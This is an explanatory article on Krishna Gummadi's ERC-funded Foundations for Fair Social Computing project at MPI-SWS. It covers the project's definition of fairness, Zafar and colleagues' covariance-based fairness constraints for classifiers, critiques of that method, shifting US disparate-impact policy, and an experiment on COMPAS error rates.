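# Krishna Gummadi's ERC project on the foundations of fair social computing

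## The grant and its definition of fairness

*Foundations for Fair Social Computing* was a research project at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Germany, funded by the European Union from 2018 to 2023. Its researchers studied the fairness of computer systems that score people, rank them or choose what they see, such as those behind credit scores, news feeds, search results and online marketplaces. They used the term "social computing" for this kind of computation, in which people supply the inputs and are affected by the outputs. They wanted exact definitions of fairness, ways to check whether a running system meets them, and methods for building systems that do.

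Krishna Gummadi, who led the project, joined the institute in 2005 as a computer networks researcher. His group built a public tool that exposed how internet providers throttle some kinds of traffic. He then moved to studying social media and later discrimination by algorithms, as he recounted in his 2019 talk *Beyond Networking*.

The European Research Council (ERC), the EU body that funds individual scientists on the merit of their proposals, funded the project under number 789373 in the call ERC-2017-ADG. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds, lists the total cost as 2,487,500 euros, all of it from the EU. Disconzi's *Foundations for Fair Social Computing*, a copy of the Commission's open data, gives the project's dates as 1 July 2018 to 30 June 2023. Researchers submitted 2,167 proposals for the call, and the ERC made 269 awards, according to MPIE's *Six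 Max Planck researchers land lucrative EU funding* (2018).

Gummadi and the project appear in the European Research Council's *ERC Advanced Grants 2017 List of Principal Investigators* (2018), which confirms that the award was an Advanced Grant. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Krishna Gummadi awarded ERC Advanced Grant* names the grant correctly in its headline, but its first sentence mistakenly calls it a "Consolidator Grant", a scheme for people earlier in their careers. Gummadi was a tenured researcher when he applied. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Krishna Gummadi appointed MPI-SWS Director* reports that he became a director of the institute on 1 June 2019, eleven months into the project.

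### Ten principles and three tasks

In the proposal's abstract, published on CORDIS, Gummadi promises ten principles of fairness for social computations. He sorts them into three families from research on organisational justice, which studies what makes employees see their treatment at work as fair. Distributive fairness concerns outcomes, procedural fairness concerns the process that leads to them, and informational fairness concerns how much people can find out about either. A woman refused a loan could complain that the bank refuses women more often than men (distributive), that it looked at her relatives' debts (procedural), and that nobody will tell her why she was refused (informational).

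The abstract identifies only the first principle, non-discrimination. The best source for the other nine is an undated set of lecture slides by Gummadi. *Discrimination in Machine Decision Making* lists ten aims under the same three headings. Gummadi does not mention the grant in the slides, so equating these aims with the grant's principles is an inference, though the number, the headings and the first item all match.

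| Family | Aims on Gummadi's slides |
|---|---|
| Distributive (outcomes) | Non-discrimination, de-segregation, fair representation, fair sharing |
| Procedural (process) | Privacy of inputs, diversity of decision processes, evolution of decision processes |
| Informational (transparency) | Understandability for designers, controllability for end users, verifiability for regulators |

Most of these are labels without definitions. On a neighbouring slide, Gummadi clarifies the first row a little by pairing each principle with a type of computation. He pairs non-discrimination with predicting a number, de-segregation with sorting people into more than two classes, and fair representation with picking a set, such as a shortlist. He pairs ranking with "fair scheduling", presumably another name for the "fair sharing" in the longer list. Only one item can be at the top at any moment, so items have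 to take turns there.

For each principle the proposal sets three tasks, which Gummadi calls operationalisation, analysis and synthesis. Operationalising a principle means restating it so that it can be measured from observations. Gummadi's example starts from a moral definition of discrimination as wrongfully imposing a relative disadvantage on people based on their membership in a salient social group. Four terms in that definition are too vague to compute with: "relative disadvantage", "wrongfully", "based on" and "salient social group". Course slides from MPI-SWS define the last term using anti-discrimination law, which protects race and gender among other traits. "Based on" has several possible readings. A strict one forbids the system any information about group membership, while a looser one lets designers use that information to train the system, as long as the system doesn't use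 it when deciding about a new person. The choice matters later because some methods for reducing discrimination need to know who belongs to which group.

In the Saarland campus's summary, "analysis" means finding out which fairness criteria a deployed system satisfies. By the 2019 talk, Gummadi was also using the word for the study of how much of one goal a designer must give up to get more of another. "Synthesis" means building a procedure that satisfies a given principle from the outset, by learning it from past data.

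### Fairness as perceived justice

The ten principles rest on a single definition of fairness. In CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, the project's final report, Gummadi's team calls a social computation fair if its participants perceive it as just. The team argues in one sentence that people who deem a computation unjust will reject its outcomes and eventually stop taking part. It therefore regards the case for fair computation in democratic societies as "self-evident".

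The argument gives whoever runs a system a prudential reason to care what participants think of it, but that reason is only as strong as the participants' freedom to leave. Participants had that freedom in the systems Gummadi first had in mind. In *Bringing transparency to algorithmic decision making in social computing systems*, Gummadi (2015) gave examples including Facebook, Reddit, Yelp and Wikipedia, which people join by choice and can leave. Employees, the subjects of organisational justice research, can resign. The argument applies less well to another of his cases, a driver for the Indian ride-hailing company Ola, who can leave the platform but loses his income from it if he does.

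The grant's definition of fairness does not work for a defendant in a criminal court. One of the project's own motivating examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses answers to a long questionnaire to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. Judges and parole officers receive the score. The defendant is a participant on any reasonable reading, because the tool uses information about her and her liberty may depend on the score, but she cannot leave. She can reject the outcome in the sense of believing it wrong, or appeal against the decision. The court will still score the next defendant, and the tool will not lose any of the people it scores, however unjust they think it is.

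The argument could still work if people other than those being scored rejected the tool. Judges can disregard the scores, and voters can remove the officials who bought the tool, which may be why the team speaks of democratic societies in particular. But the argument would then depend on the perceptions of judges and voters, most of whom never expect to be scored themselves, and a majority may be comfortable with a tool whose errors fall mainly on a minority.

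A defendant knows her own score but not how often the tool is wrong about people of her race compared with others. Reporters at the news organisation ProPublica needed the records of several thousand defendants to work that out. A badly skewed tool could therefore seem just to everyone it scores, and by the definition it would then be fair. Taken literally, the definition would let an operator make a system fairer by advertising it better. A sound tool could also count as unfair, since a person who would lose under any sensible rule may still feel wronged.

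Gummadi's other work suggests that he did not take the grant's definition of fairness literally. In *Understanding, Predicting, & Influencing Human Decision Making*, lectures he gave at a 2017 summer school, he asked what role moral instincts should have in reasoning about fairness. He pointed to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's method of adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases to each other until they agree. On that approach, people's perceptions are evidence about what is just, but they can be overruled. Gummadi's definition of discrimination goes further and leaves perception out altogether, since a disadvantage can be wrongful whether or not anybody notices it. The statistical measures that he and his colleagues built on that definition also leave out perception and compare only decisions or errors between groups.

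The more workable reading is that the project used perceptions of injustice to decide which problems to study. In the abstract Gummadi writes that the ten principles "cover a variety of unfairness perceptions", so each principle can be taken as the formal version of a recurring complaint. Whether a system respects the principle is then a factual matter. This reading also fits the abstract of his TU Delft lecture *Foundations for Fair Social Computing* (2023), from towards the end of the project. It describes worries that computing systems neglect their users' well-being and the welfare of society, disregard laws and norms, and escape accountability. A system could do all of these things even if its users were perfectly happy with it.

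### What existed before the grant

Non-discrimination was by far the most developed of the ten principles when Gummadi applied, and most of the work that made his group known in this field predates the grant. MPI-SWS's publication list, *(F)airness, (A)ccountability, (T)ransparency and (E)xplainability in Data-driven Decision Systems*, gives the dates. In July 2015, Muhammad Bilal Zafar, then Gummadi's doctoral student, and colleagues presented a first version of "fairness constraints" at a workshop in Lille. These are conditions on a system's training that limit how unfair the result can be. The full paper appeared in April 2017, as did a second paper, on groups of people who suffer errors at different rates, which the researchers had presented at a workshop in November 2016. They presented a third, on fairness as what each group of people would prefer, at a workshop in August 2017 and at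 a major machine learning conference that December.

The ERC's call closed on 31 August 2017, according to the notice reproduced in DevelopmentAid's *Horizon 2020 (2014 - 2020)* (2017). Gummadi therefore wrote the proposal when the first two papers were in print and the third was in circulation. The abstract presents fairness constraints as a recent breakthrough by his group and the remaining nine principles as future work. The project began ten months after the deadline.

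These notions therefore predate the grant. CORDIS's list of the project's outputs, *Foundations for Fair Social Computing*, includes an article by Zafar and colleagues, "Fairness constraints: A flexible approach for fair classification", but this is the 2019 journal version of work they had started four years earlier. The grant broadened the research, and the list's nearly fifty entries include papers on school district boundaries, Amazon's recommendations and the order in which Bitcoin miners process payments. It also changed the scale of the group. In his *Curriculum Vitae*, from about early 2018, Gummadi puts his base funding from the institute at 2.4 million euros over more than twelve years, slightly less than the ERC then gave him for five.

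### The vocabulary of classification

The early papers all concern classifiers, which are rules learned from past cases that give each person a positive or negative decision. Gummadi's lectures use the example of a bank predicting who will repay a loan. A simplified version with invented numbers is enough to introduce the terms.

Suppose the bank knows each applicant's yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of euros. It computes a score by taking the income and subtracting 1.5 times the debt and then 20, and it grants the loan if the score is above zero. Someone with an income of 50 and a debt of 10 scores 50 − 15 − 20 = 15 and gets the loan. Someone with an income of 38 and a debt of 16 scores 38 − 24 − 20 = −6 and is refused. On a chart of income against debt, the applicants who score exactly zero form a straight line, called the decision boundary, which separates the people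 the classifier accepts from those it rejects. Dividing an applicant's score by a constant (about 1.8 here) gives their signed distance from the boundary, roughly +8.3 for the first applicant and −3.3 for the second.

A training program finds the numbers one and a half and 20, so nobody at the bank has to choose them. It uses data on past borrowers to look for the boundary that makes the predictions as accurate as possible. Accuracy is the only criterion, so who bears the errors has no effect on the result.

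The score does not use gender, which is a sensitive attribute, a trait on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The bank may keep it in a separate column or not record it at all. Leaving gender out of the score does not make the decisions independent of it. If women in the bank's records earn less on average than men, the bank will turn down a larger share of them.

To check whether the classifier is right, the bank needs ground truth, meaning reliable information on what the correct decision was in a past case. Here that is whether the borrower repaid. The decisions of former loan officers would be a poor substitute, because a classifier that learns from them will reproduce any prejudice they contain. Repayment records are also incomplete, since the bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

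Suppose the bank now tests the classifier on 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 800 repaid and 200 defaulted. The classifier would have refused 80 of the 800 who repaid. These are false negatives, so the false negative rate is 10 per cent. It would also have accepted 60 of the 200 who defaulted, a false positive rate of 30 per cent. The two rates have different denominators, so one can change without the other, and each can differ between groups. If 240 of the borrowers who repaid were women, and 48 of the 80 wrongly refused were women, the false negative rate would be 20 per cent for women and under 6 per cent for men.

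Which error harms the person being judged depends on what "positive" means. For the bank it means a loan, so a false negative denies a reliable applicant credit, while a false positive mostly costs the bank money. In studies of COMPAS it means a prediction that the defendant will reoffend, so the serious error is a false positive, which marks someone as dangerous who would not have reoffended.

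## Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US anti-discrimination law recognises two kinds of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact, and leaving gender out of the bank's score guards against only the first. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. It covers decisions that openly depend on a sensitive attribute or on a substitute chosen because it tracks one. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) gives literacy tests for voters as an example of such a substitute. Disparate impact is unjustified harm that a neutral-looking practice does to a protected group, intended or not.

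Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, proposed a way to train classifiers that avoid both. The formal definitions are clearest in the longer journal version, by Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Constraints*. Write x for the features the classifier receives, z for the sensitive attribute (0 for one group, 1 for the other) and ŷ for the decision, where 1 is positive. A classifier is free of disparate treatment if

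P(ŷ | x, z) = P(ŷ | x),

so that learning a person's gender, on top of everything else about them, doesn't change the probability of any decision. It is free of disparate impact if

P(ŷ = 1 | z = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | z = 1),

so that both groups receive the positive decision at the same rate. The word "unjustified" has dropped out here. A court can let a disparity stand if the employer has a good reason for it, but the formula makes no such exception.

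Exact equality is rare in practice, so the 2017 paper uses a softer standard, the p%-rule. It requires the lower group's rate of positive decisions to be at least p per cent of the higher group's:

min( P(ŷ=1 | z=1) / P(ŷ=1 | z=0), P(ŷ=1 | z=0) / P(ŷ=1 | z=1) ) ≥ p/100.

A bank that lends to 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women satisfies only a 60%-rule, because the rate for women is 60 per cent of the rate for men. This is below the 80 per cent benchmark of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination.

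The simplest way to avoid disparate treatment is to delete gender from the data, but the disparate impact remains because of the gap in incomes. Giving women a lower cut-off, say a score of −10 where men need zero, is the simplest way to avoid that impact. But this is disparate treatment, because the applicant who scored −6 would get the loan as a woman and not as a man. The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates would have been promoted, and the Court held that this was disparate treatment.

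### Replacing the p%-rule with a covariance

Zafar and his colleagues' solution was to use the sensitive attribute while training the classifier and withhold it afterwards. Ideally, the training program would look for the most accurate boundary that satisfies, say, the 80%-rule. Such programs repeatedly make small adjustments to the boundary in whichever direction improves the result. The p%-rule gives them almost no indication of which direction that is, because it depends on counts that change only when the boundary passes over a person. The rule is also non-convex. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so a program that keeps going downhill reaches the lowest point. On a non-convex surface, it can get stuck in a higher hollow.

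The researchers therefore replaced the count with a measure based on distance, the decision boundary covariance:

(1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄) d(x_i).

N is the number of people, z̄ is the average of z, and d(x_i) is person i's signed distance from the boundary. For a linear classifier, the researchers use the score itself as the distance. If the groups are equally large, z̄ is one half, so each member of group 1 adds half their distance to the sum and each member of group 0 subtracts half of theirs. The covariance is positive when group 1 is, on average, further towards the accepted side than group 0. For groups of any size, it equals the gap between their average distances multiplied by both groups' shares of the population. Any small movement of the boundary changes the covariance slightly, and using it keeps the problem convex for the classifiers in the paper.

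Training then means solving

minimise L(θ) subject to −c ≤ covariance ≤ c.

Here θ stands for the numbers that fix the boundary, and L(θ) is the loss, a smooth measure of how badly the classifier fits past cases. The designer picks c. A large c leaves the ordinary classifier unchanged, and a c of zero forces the groups' average distances to match. These limits on the covariance are the "fairness constraints" of the title. For each c, the program finds the boundary with the lowest loss within that limit, so no other boundary has both a lower loss and a lower covariance. A designer can add a separate constraint for each sensitive attribute, and can handle race by splitting it into several yes-or-no attributes. The finished classifier needs only x as input, so its users don't have to supply an applicant's gender.

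The same ingredients give a version of "business necessity", the defence that lets an employer keep a practice with a disparate impact because the business needs it. As Zafar and colleagues read the doctrine, the employer must still choose the practice with the least disparate impact that delivers the required performance. They turn the problem round:

minimise |covariance| subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) L(θ*),

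where θ* is the unconstrained optimum. Setting γ to 0.05 allows 5 per cent more loss, which is not the same as 5 per cent more errors. The researchers write that γ = 0 yields the most fairness possible at no cost in accuracy. Usually, though, only one boundary attains the minimum loss in logistic regression, the standard method they mostly use, and γ = 0 just returns that boundary. A stricter variant caps the loss for each person separately, so that a designer can guarantee that nobody whom the ordinary classifier accepts will now be refused.

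Under this formula, whoever sets γ decides how much performance a business needs, which is a hard legal question. The formula also measures performance by agreement with past decisions, but the researchers recommend disparate impact as a criterion for cases where those decisions may be biased. An employer could therefore claim business necessity to justify repeating its own past biases.

### Where the covariance fails

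Averages and counts can disagree, as a few invented cases show. The classifier accepts everyone with a positive distance.

| Case | Group 0 | Group 1 | Accepted | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, −1, −1, 5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 25% and 100% | 0 |
| A, with 1 subtracted from every distance | −2, −2, −2, 4 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 25% and 0% | 0 |
| B | −1, 1 | −1, 3 | 50% and 50% | 0.25 |

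In case A the classifier accepts one person in four from group 0 and everybody from group 1. Both groups still have an average distance of 0.5, because the accepted person in group 0 has a distance of 5, which offsets the negative distances of the three who are refused. The covariance is therefore (1/8)[−½ × 2 + ½ × 2] = 0, and the constraint holds even with c = 0.

Case B has the opposite problem. The acceptance rates are equal, but the average distances are 0 and 1, so the covariance is (1/4)[−½ × 0 + ½ × 2] = 0.25. This contradicts the claim, in both versions of the paper, that equal acceptance rates imply a covariance of approximately zero when the training set is large enough. Copying these four people a million times would leave the covariance at 0.25. The claim holds if the average distance is the same in both groups, but equal acceptance rates don't guarantee that. A designer who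 set c to zero would rule out a classifier with equal acceptance rates, and might lose accuracy without making the rates any more equal.

In the 2019 version, Zafar and colleagues acknowledge the failure in case A and give a similar example. One woman far from the boundary cancels out five who fall just short, so the classifier accepts 17 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men at zero covariance. They reply that outliers are a problem for any learning task and that one might remove them first. Removing them is hard when they are ordinary people with strong applications. In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) counted 7.61 per cent of cases in a standard income dataset as unusually far from the boundary, and 5.12 per cent in the COMPAS data. Almost all of them were on the positive side. They propose passing each distance through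 an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 to limit how much any one person can count.

The second row of the table shows a flaw unrelated to outliers. Moving the boundary reversed the advantage between the groups without changing the covariance. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) proved in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that adding the same constant to every score never changes the covariance, however much it changes the acceptance rates, because the weights z_i − z̄ add up to zero.

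They also found that the constraint has little effect on flexible classifiers, which can draw very irregular boundaries. In a test on 1,000 people, tightening the limit narrowed the gap in acceptance rates for a simple classifier but left it unchanged for a complex one. A flexible classifier can satisfy the constraint by shifting a few people's scores a long way, which changes the average score but hardly changes how many people are accepted. Their own method, SearchFair, adds a penalty for unfairness to the loss, checks the actual acceptance rates, and adjusts the penalty until the rates match. It came close to equal rates on six datasets, sometimes with slightly more errors.

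### The Adult and Bank experiments

Whether these failures matter depends on how people are distributed around the boundary. Zafar and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets. The Adult dataset covers 45,222 people. The task is to predict from 14 features whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and the sensitive attribute is gender. The Bank dataset covers 41,188 clients. The task is to predict from 20 features whether a client will take out a term deposit, and the sensitive attribute is whether the client is aged between 25 and 60. They trained on 70 per cent of each dataset, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over five random splits.

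In the journal version, ordinary logistic regression classified 84.6 per cent of cases correctly on Adult and gave positive predictions to 8 per cent of women and 26 per cent of men, which is about a 31%-rule. On Bank, it classified 91.1 per cent of cases correctly and gave positive predictions to 6 per cent of clients aged 25 to 60 and 25 per cent of the others, about a 24%-rule. As the researchers lowered c, the p%-rule rose on both datasets, and zero covariance corresponded to a 100%-rule on the training data. The covariance therefore worked as a substitute for the p%-rule here, at least for simple classifiers. A rival method that alters the training data never reached an 80%-rule.

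The researchers describe the loss of accuracy as often small. In their plots, it reaches five or six percentage points on the Adult dataset and about one on Bank. But predicting a low income for everybody would be right for 75 per cent of the Adult data, and ordinary logistic regression is only nine points more accurate than that. On Bank, it is only two points more accurate than predicting no deposit for anybody, which would be right for 89 per cent of the data. The constraint can therefore remove about half of the classifier's advantage over these trivial predictions.

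The Bank result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because accuracy could hardly have fallen much. Only 1,978 clients, about 5 per cent, were outside the 25-to-60 age range, so cutting their rate of positive predictions from 25 to 6 per cent changed the prediction for fewer than one client in a hundred. The constrained classifier evened out the rates only by taking positive predictions away from these clients, so nobody gained, whereas on Adult it moved women into the positive class as well as moving men out.

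The researchers generated 4,000 artificial cases, about half of them positive, so that they could control how strongly group membership correlated with the right answer. When the correlation was weaker, the two groups' acceptance rates started at 33 and 74 per cent, and equalising them lowered accuracy from 87 to 74 per cent. When it was stronger, the rates started at 21 and 87 per cent, and equalising them lowered accuracy from 87 to 60 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

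The 2019 version extends the method to groups that suffer errors at different rates, and measures disparate impact as the difference between acceptance rates instead of their ratio. It also compares the method with post-processing, which here means using a separate cut-off for each group. Post-processing gave the best trade-off of all the methods. To make the comparison fairer, Zafar and colleagues let their own classifier use gender too. On the Adult dataset, it then reached 83.9 per cent accuracy but left a gap of 9 points between men and women, half the original gap. Separate cut-offs reached 84.0 per cent with a gap of 7 points, or 82.8 per cent with a gap of 1.

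### The proxy objection

Lipton and colleagues argue that withholding gender at decision time has fewer benefits and greater drawbacks than it appears to. They first observe that a classifier without access to gender can equalize the groups' acceptance rates only if the other features contain information about gender. Otherwise, it could do so only by accepting everybody or nobody.

The constrained classifier therefore gives weight to features because they indicate gender, even when they are irrelevant to the job. In the extreme case, where the other features determine gender completely, any rule that uses gender openly has a counterpart that makes the same decisions using only those features. The counterpart passes the formal test for disparate treatment, but Lipton and colleagues see no reason for the law to prefer it.

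Usually the features reveal gender only in part, so the help goes to people whose features resemble women's. Lipton and colleagues invented 2,000 job candidates whose past hiring had depended only on work experience, of which men had more. The data also recorded hair length. When they ran Zafar and colleagues' own code on these data, it evened out the hiring rates by favouring long hair. Some short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience lost jobs they would have got before, and some long-haired men gained jobs. Within each gender, the ranking no longer followed experience.

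A short proof shows why a blind classifier can lose accuracy. Suppose it accepts 20 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men. Separate thresholds for each group can keep those rates while accepting the women and men most likely to be qualified. Accuracy then rises, unless the blind classifier had already picked the same people. The proof assumes that the designer knows the true probabilities, which Lipton and colleagues concede can be difficult to estimate from unbalanced data.

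They then took about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science and added artificial bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The ordinary classifier satisfied a 71.4%-rule. The covariance constraint raised this to 77.6 per cent, its maximum. Group thresholds gave only slightly more at the same accuracy, 78.3 per cent, but could also reach about 100 per cent with the loss of less than one further point of accuracy. The constraint changed 43 admissions to rejections, including those of five women. Results on five public datasets were more mixed. The table shows the p%-rule each method achieved, with accuracy in brackets.

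| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Covariance constraint | Group thresholds, at the constrained classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 31 (85%) | 29 (85%) | 53 |
| Bank marketing | 82 (89%) | 102 (89%) | 100 |
| Credit default | 88 (82%) | 85 (74%) | 100 |
| Employee attrition | 65 (87%) | 69 (86%) | 100 |
| Customer attrition | 49 (80%) | 84 (79%) | 100 |

A figure above 100 means the other group did better. The income data come from the same source as Adult, where Zafar and his colleagues had come close to equal rates. Lohaus and colleagues also got reasonable results on Adult when they used the constraint with simple classifiers, so the failure in the first row is probably due to the particular set-up. The arguments about proxies and ranking don't depend on that failure.

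Zafar and his colleagues reply that group thresholds are the plainest form of disparate treatment, since the decision-maker must know each person's gender or race and hold people to different standards because of it. Even if group thresholds would be more accurate, that doesn't help an employer who can't lawfully use them. Their method also works when the decision-maker has no record of the attribute.

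The reply justifies avoiding open thresholds, but it doesn't show that the blind classifier is lawful. Disparate treatment includes the deliberate use of proxies, as Zafar and colleagues acknowledge. They mention redlining, the use of neighbourhood as a stand-in for race, but restrict their paper to explicit disparate treatment. Their classifier therefore satisfies the formula but may still be unlawful. Open preference, meanwhile, is not always illegal. In *Weber* and *Johnson* the Supreme Court allowed some voluntary affirmative action plans. Those decisions still stand, according to J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026), although the EEOC has withdrawn its guidelines on such plans.

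### US policy in 2025 and 2026

The federal government has meanwhile turned against disparate impact. Bloomberg Law reported in September 2025 that the EEOC would close workers' disparate-impact complaints, according to a letter to the agency's chair from Scott, a Democratic member of Congress. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the agency's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Courthouse News). In the office's view, liability should cover only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

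According to *The Big Ten*, a summary by the law firm Constangy, the EEOC's 2026 agenda includes withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, which contain the 80 per cent benchmark. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. In July the EEOC (2026) also proposed to stop requiring workforce reports EEO-1 to EEO-6, which supply demographic data for spotting disparities. The statute has not changed. The law firm Ogletree points out that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue over disparate impact, and that employers would lose a safe harbour for tests they have validated if the guidelines were withdrawn. Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a case on disparate-impact liability is also on its way to the Supreme Court.

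The Justice Department's opinion would weaken both legal supports of the 2017 method. An employer could establish business necessity by showing only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful. A plaintiff would have to offer an equally effective alternative that does less harm. Equal effectiveness corresponds roughly to γ = 0 in the notation above, where logistic regression usually yields no such alternative. The opinion also faults the guidelines because they "pressure employers to engage in race-based decision-making". An employer who uses race in training to even out hiring rates is doing something close to that, even if the finished classifier never receives anybody's race. Withholding the attribute at decision time may therefore protect employers less than it seemed to in 2017.

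## Unequal error rates and group preferences

Neither of the two legal notions takes account of whether the decisions are right. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, proposed a third notion that does. A classifier shows disparate mistreatment if it misclassifies the members of one group more often than the members of another. The researchers count errors in five ways: as a share of everybody, of the truly negative cases, of the truly positive cases, of the people labelled positive, or of the people labelled negative. Write y for the right answer, coded as 1 or −1, and ŷ for the decision. Equal false positive rates then require

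P(ŷ ≠ y | y = −1, z = 0) = P(ŷ ≠ y | y = −1, z = 1),

and the other four conditions differ only in whom they count. Hardt, Price and Srebro worked on the same idea at the same time. They called equal false positive and false negative rates together "equalized odds", the name most later papers use.

Zafar and colleagues illustrate the difference with six invented pedestrians and three classifiers that decide whom the police should stop on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon.

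| Pedestrian | Bulge in clothing | Near a crime scene | Armed | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | stop | stop |
| Man 2 | yes | no | yes | stop | stop | – |
| Man 3 | no | yes | no | stop | – | stop |
| Woman 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | – | stop |
| Woman 2 | yes | no | no | stop | stop | stop |
| Woman 3 | no | no | yes | – | stop | – |

C1 makes the same decision for men and women with the same features, so it has no disparate treatment. It stops all the men but only two of the women, which is disparate impact, and it misses one of the two armed women but neither of the armed men, which is disparate mistreatment. C2 stops two people of each sex, so it has no disparate impact. But it stops the first man and not the first woman, whose features are identical, which is disparate treatment, and it classifies every man correctly but two women incorrectly,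 which is disparate mistreatment. C3 also stops two people of each sex. Its error rates match because it stops the one unarmed person and misses one of the two armed people of each sex, but it treats the second man and the second woman differently.

C3, the only classifier without disparate mistreatment, is also the least accurate. It misclassifies four of the six people, while C2 misclassifies two. A classifier with equal error rates can therefore be equally bad for everyone. A designer doesn't have to choose between the notions of fairness in this example, even though each of the three classifiers fails at least one test. A rule that stops only people with both features would stop the first man and the first woman and miss one armed person of each sex, so it would pass all three tests with two errors.

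### Ground truth and the police

The researchers propose the new notion for cases where ground truth is available and reserve disparate impact for cases where it is not. They argue that reliable outcomes can justify a difference in how often groups receive the positive decision. Forcing these rates to match would then mean turning down qualified people, which they call reverse discrimination. In their view, outcomes do not justify unequal error rates in the same way. A designer can choose to equalise only the kind of error that does the most harm in a given case.

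The argument depends on accurate ground truth, and the COMPAS data are a weak case because they record only the reoffending that police detect. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 defendants, of whom 400 really reoffend, and the police catch 300 of them in the group they watch closely but 200 in the other. A perfect tool that flags exactly the 800 reoffenders would seem to have a false positive rate of 14 per cent (100 of 700) in the first group and 25 per cent (200 of 800) in the second. A designer who equalised these rates would add errors to a perfect tool, to the benefit of the group the police watch less. A tool trained on such records learns to predict arrest instead of reoffending, and testing it against the same records won't reveal the mistake.

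*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) left COMPAS out of its experiments because earlier work had found that the data contained measurement bias and features that reveal the outcome being predicted. A weapon search is better evidence than an arrest record, but only for the people the police stop. Nobody knows how many armed pedestrians the police didn't stop, so a study of real stops can't measure false negatives.

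### Training on the mistakes

Zafar and his colleagues again replaced the count with a covariance, but this time it covers only misclassified people. For each person they compute

g = min(0, y · d(x)),

where d(x) is the signed distance from the boundary. If the classifier is right, y and d(x) have the same sign and g is zero. Someone on the wrong side by 3 units has g = −3. To target false positives alone, the researchers set g to zero for everyone who is truly positive, and for false negatives they do the reverse. Training minimises the usual loss subject to

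−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄) g_i ≤ c,

with a separate pair of limits for each kind of error.

Unlike the earlier method, this one isn't guaranteed to find the best boundary. Its constraint adds one group's sum and subtracts the other's, which makes it a difference between two convex functions, so the problem is no longer convex. The researchers solve it with a heuristic called disciplined convex-concave programming, which repeatedly replaces the nonconvex part with a straight-line approximation and solves the resulting easier problem. They report that it works well in practice.

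Narrowing the gap between groups in one kind of error can also widen the gap in the other. In one artificial dataset, one group had higher rates of both errors, with gaps of 25 points in false positives and 14 in false negatives. Constraining only false negatives cut their gap to 4 points but widened the false positive gap to 55. Constraining both reduced the gaps to 1 and 6 points and lowered accuracy from 80 to 69 per cent.

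### The COMPAS experiment

The test on real data used ProPublica's records of people screened with COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The researchers kept the 5,278 people who were black or white. They trained a logistic regression model on half of them to predict reoffending within two years from age, gender, race, prior offences and the degree of the charge. According to the records, 52 per cent of the black defendants and 39 per cent of the white defendants reoffended.

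Without constraints, the classifier was right in 66.8 per cent of cases. Its false positive rate was 35 per cent for black defendants and 17 per cent for white defendants, while its false negative rates were 31 per cent and 61 per cent respectively. Its errors therefore tended to be too harsh on black defendants and too lenient on white ones. Each gap in the table is the rate for black defendants minus the rate for white defendants.

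| Method | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.668 | 0.18 | −0.30 |
| Covariance constraint, both errors | 0.661 | 0.03 | −0.11 |
| Extra penalties on one group's errors, both | 0.660 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| Post-processing, both errors | 0.645 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Post-processing, false positives only | 0.659 | 0.02 | −0.08 |

The covariance constraint removed most of the disparity while lowering accuracy by less than one point. But the crude baseline in the third row, which the researchers wrote for comparison, did about as well. It retrains the classifier with increasingly heavy penalties on the disadvantaged group's errors. On the artificial data it did much worse than the constraint. Only the post-processing method of Hardt and his colleagues closed both gaps, and it lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

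Zafar and his colleagues think the remaining gaps are probably due to the small training set of 2,639 people. The formula suggests another cause. It averages g over everyone in a group, but a false positive rate counts only those who did not reoffend. If the false positives in both groups lie equally far from the boundary, a covariance of zero means that they make up the same share of each group, say 12 per cent. The false positive rate is then 25 per cent for black defendants and 20 per cent for white ones, because a smaller share of black defendants did not reoffend. If false negatives make up 20 per cent of each group, the same reasoning gives false negative rates of 38 and 51 per cent. These gaps of 5 and −13 points have the same signs as those in the experiment and are of similar size, and more data would not remove them. In the artificial datasets half of each group was positive, so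 the problem could not appear.

According to a footnote, every method in this experiment also used race when making decisions, so the experiment did not show that the constraint can remove disparate treatment and disparate mistreatment together. The researchers tested that combination only on artificial data, where withholding group membership lowered accuracy by about five more points in most comparisons.

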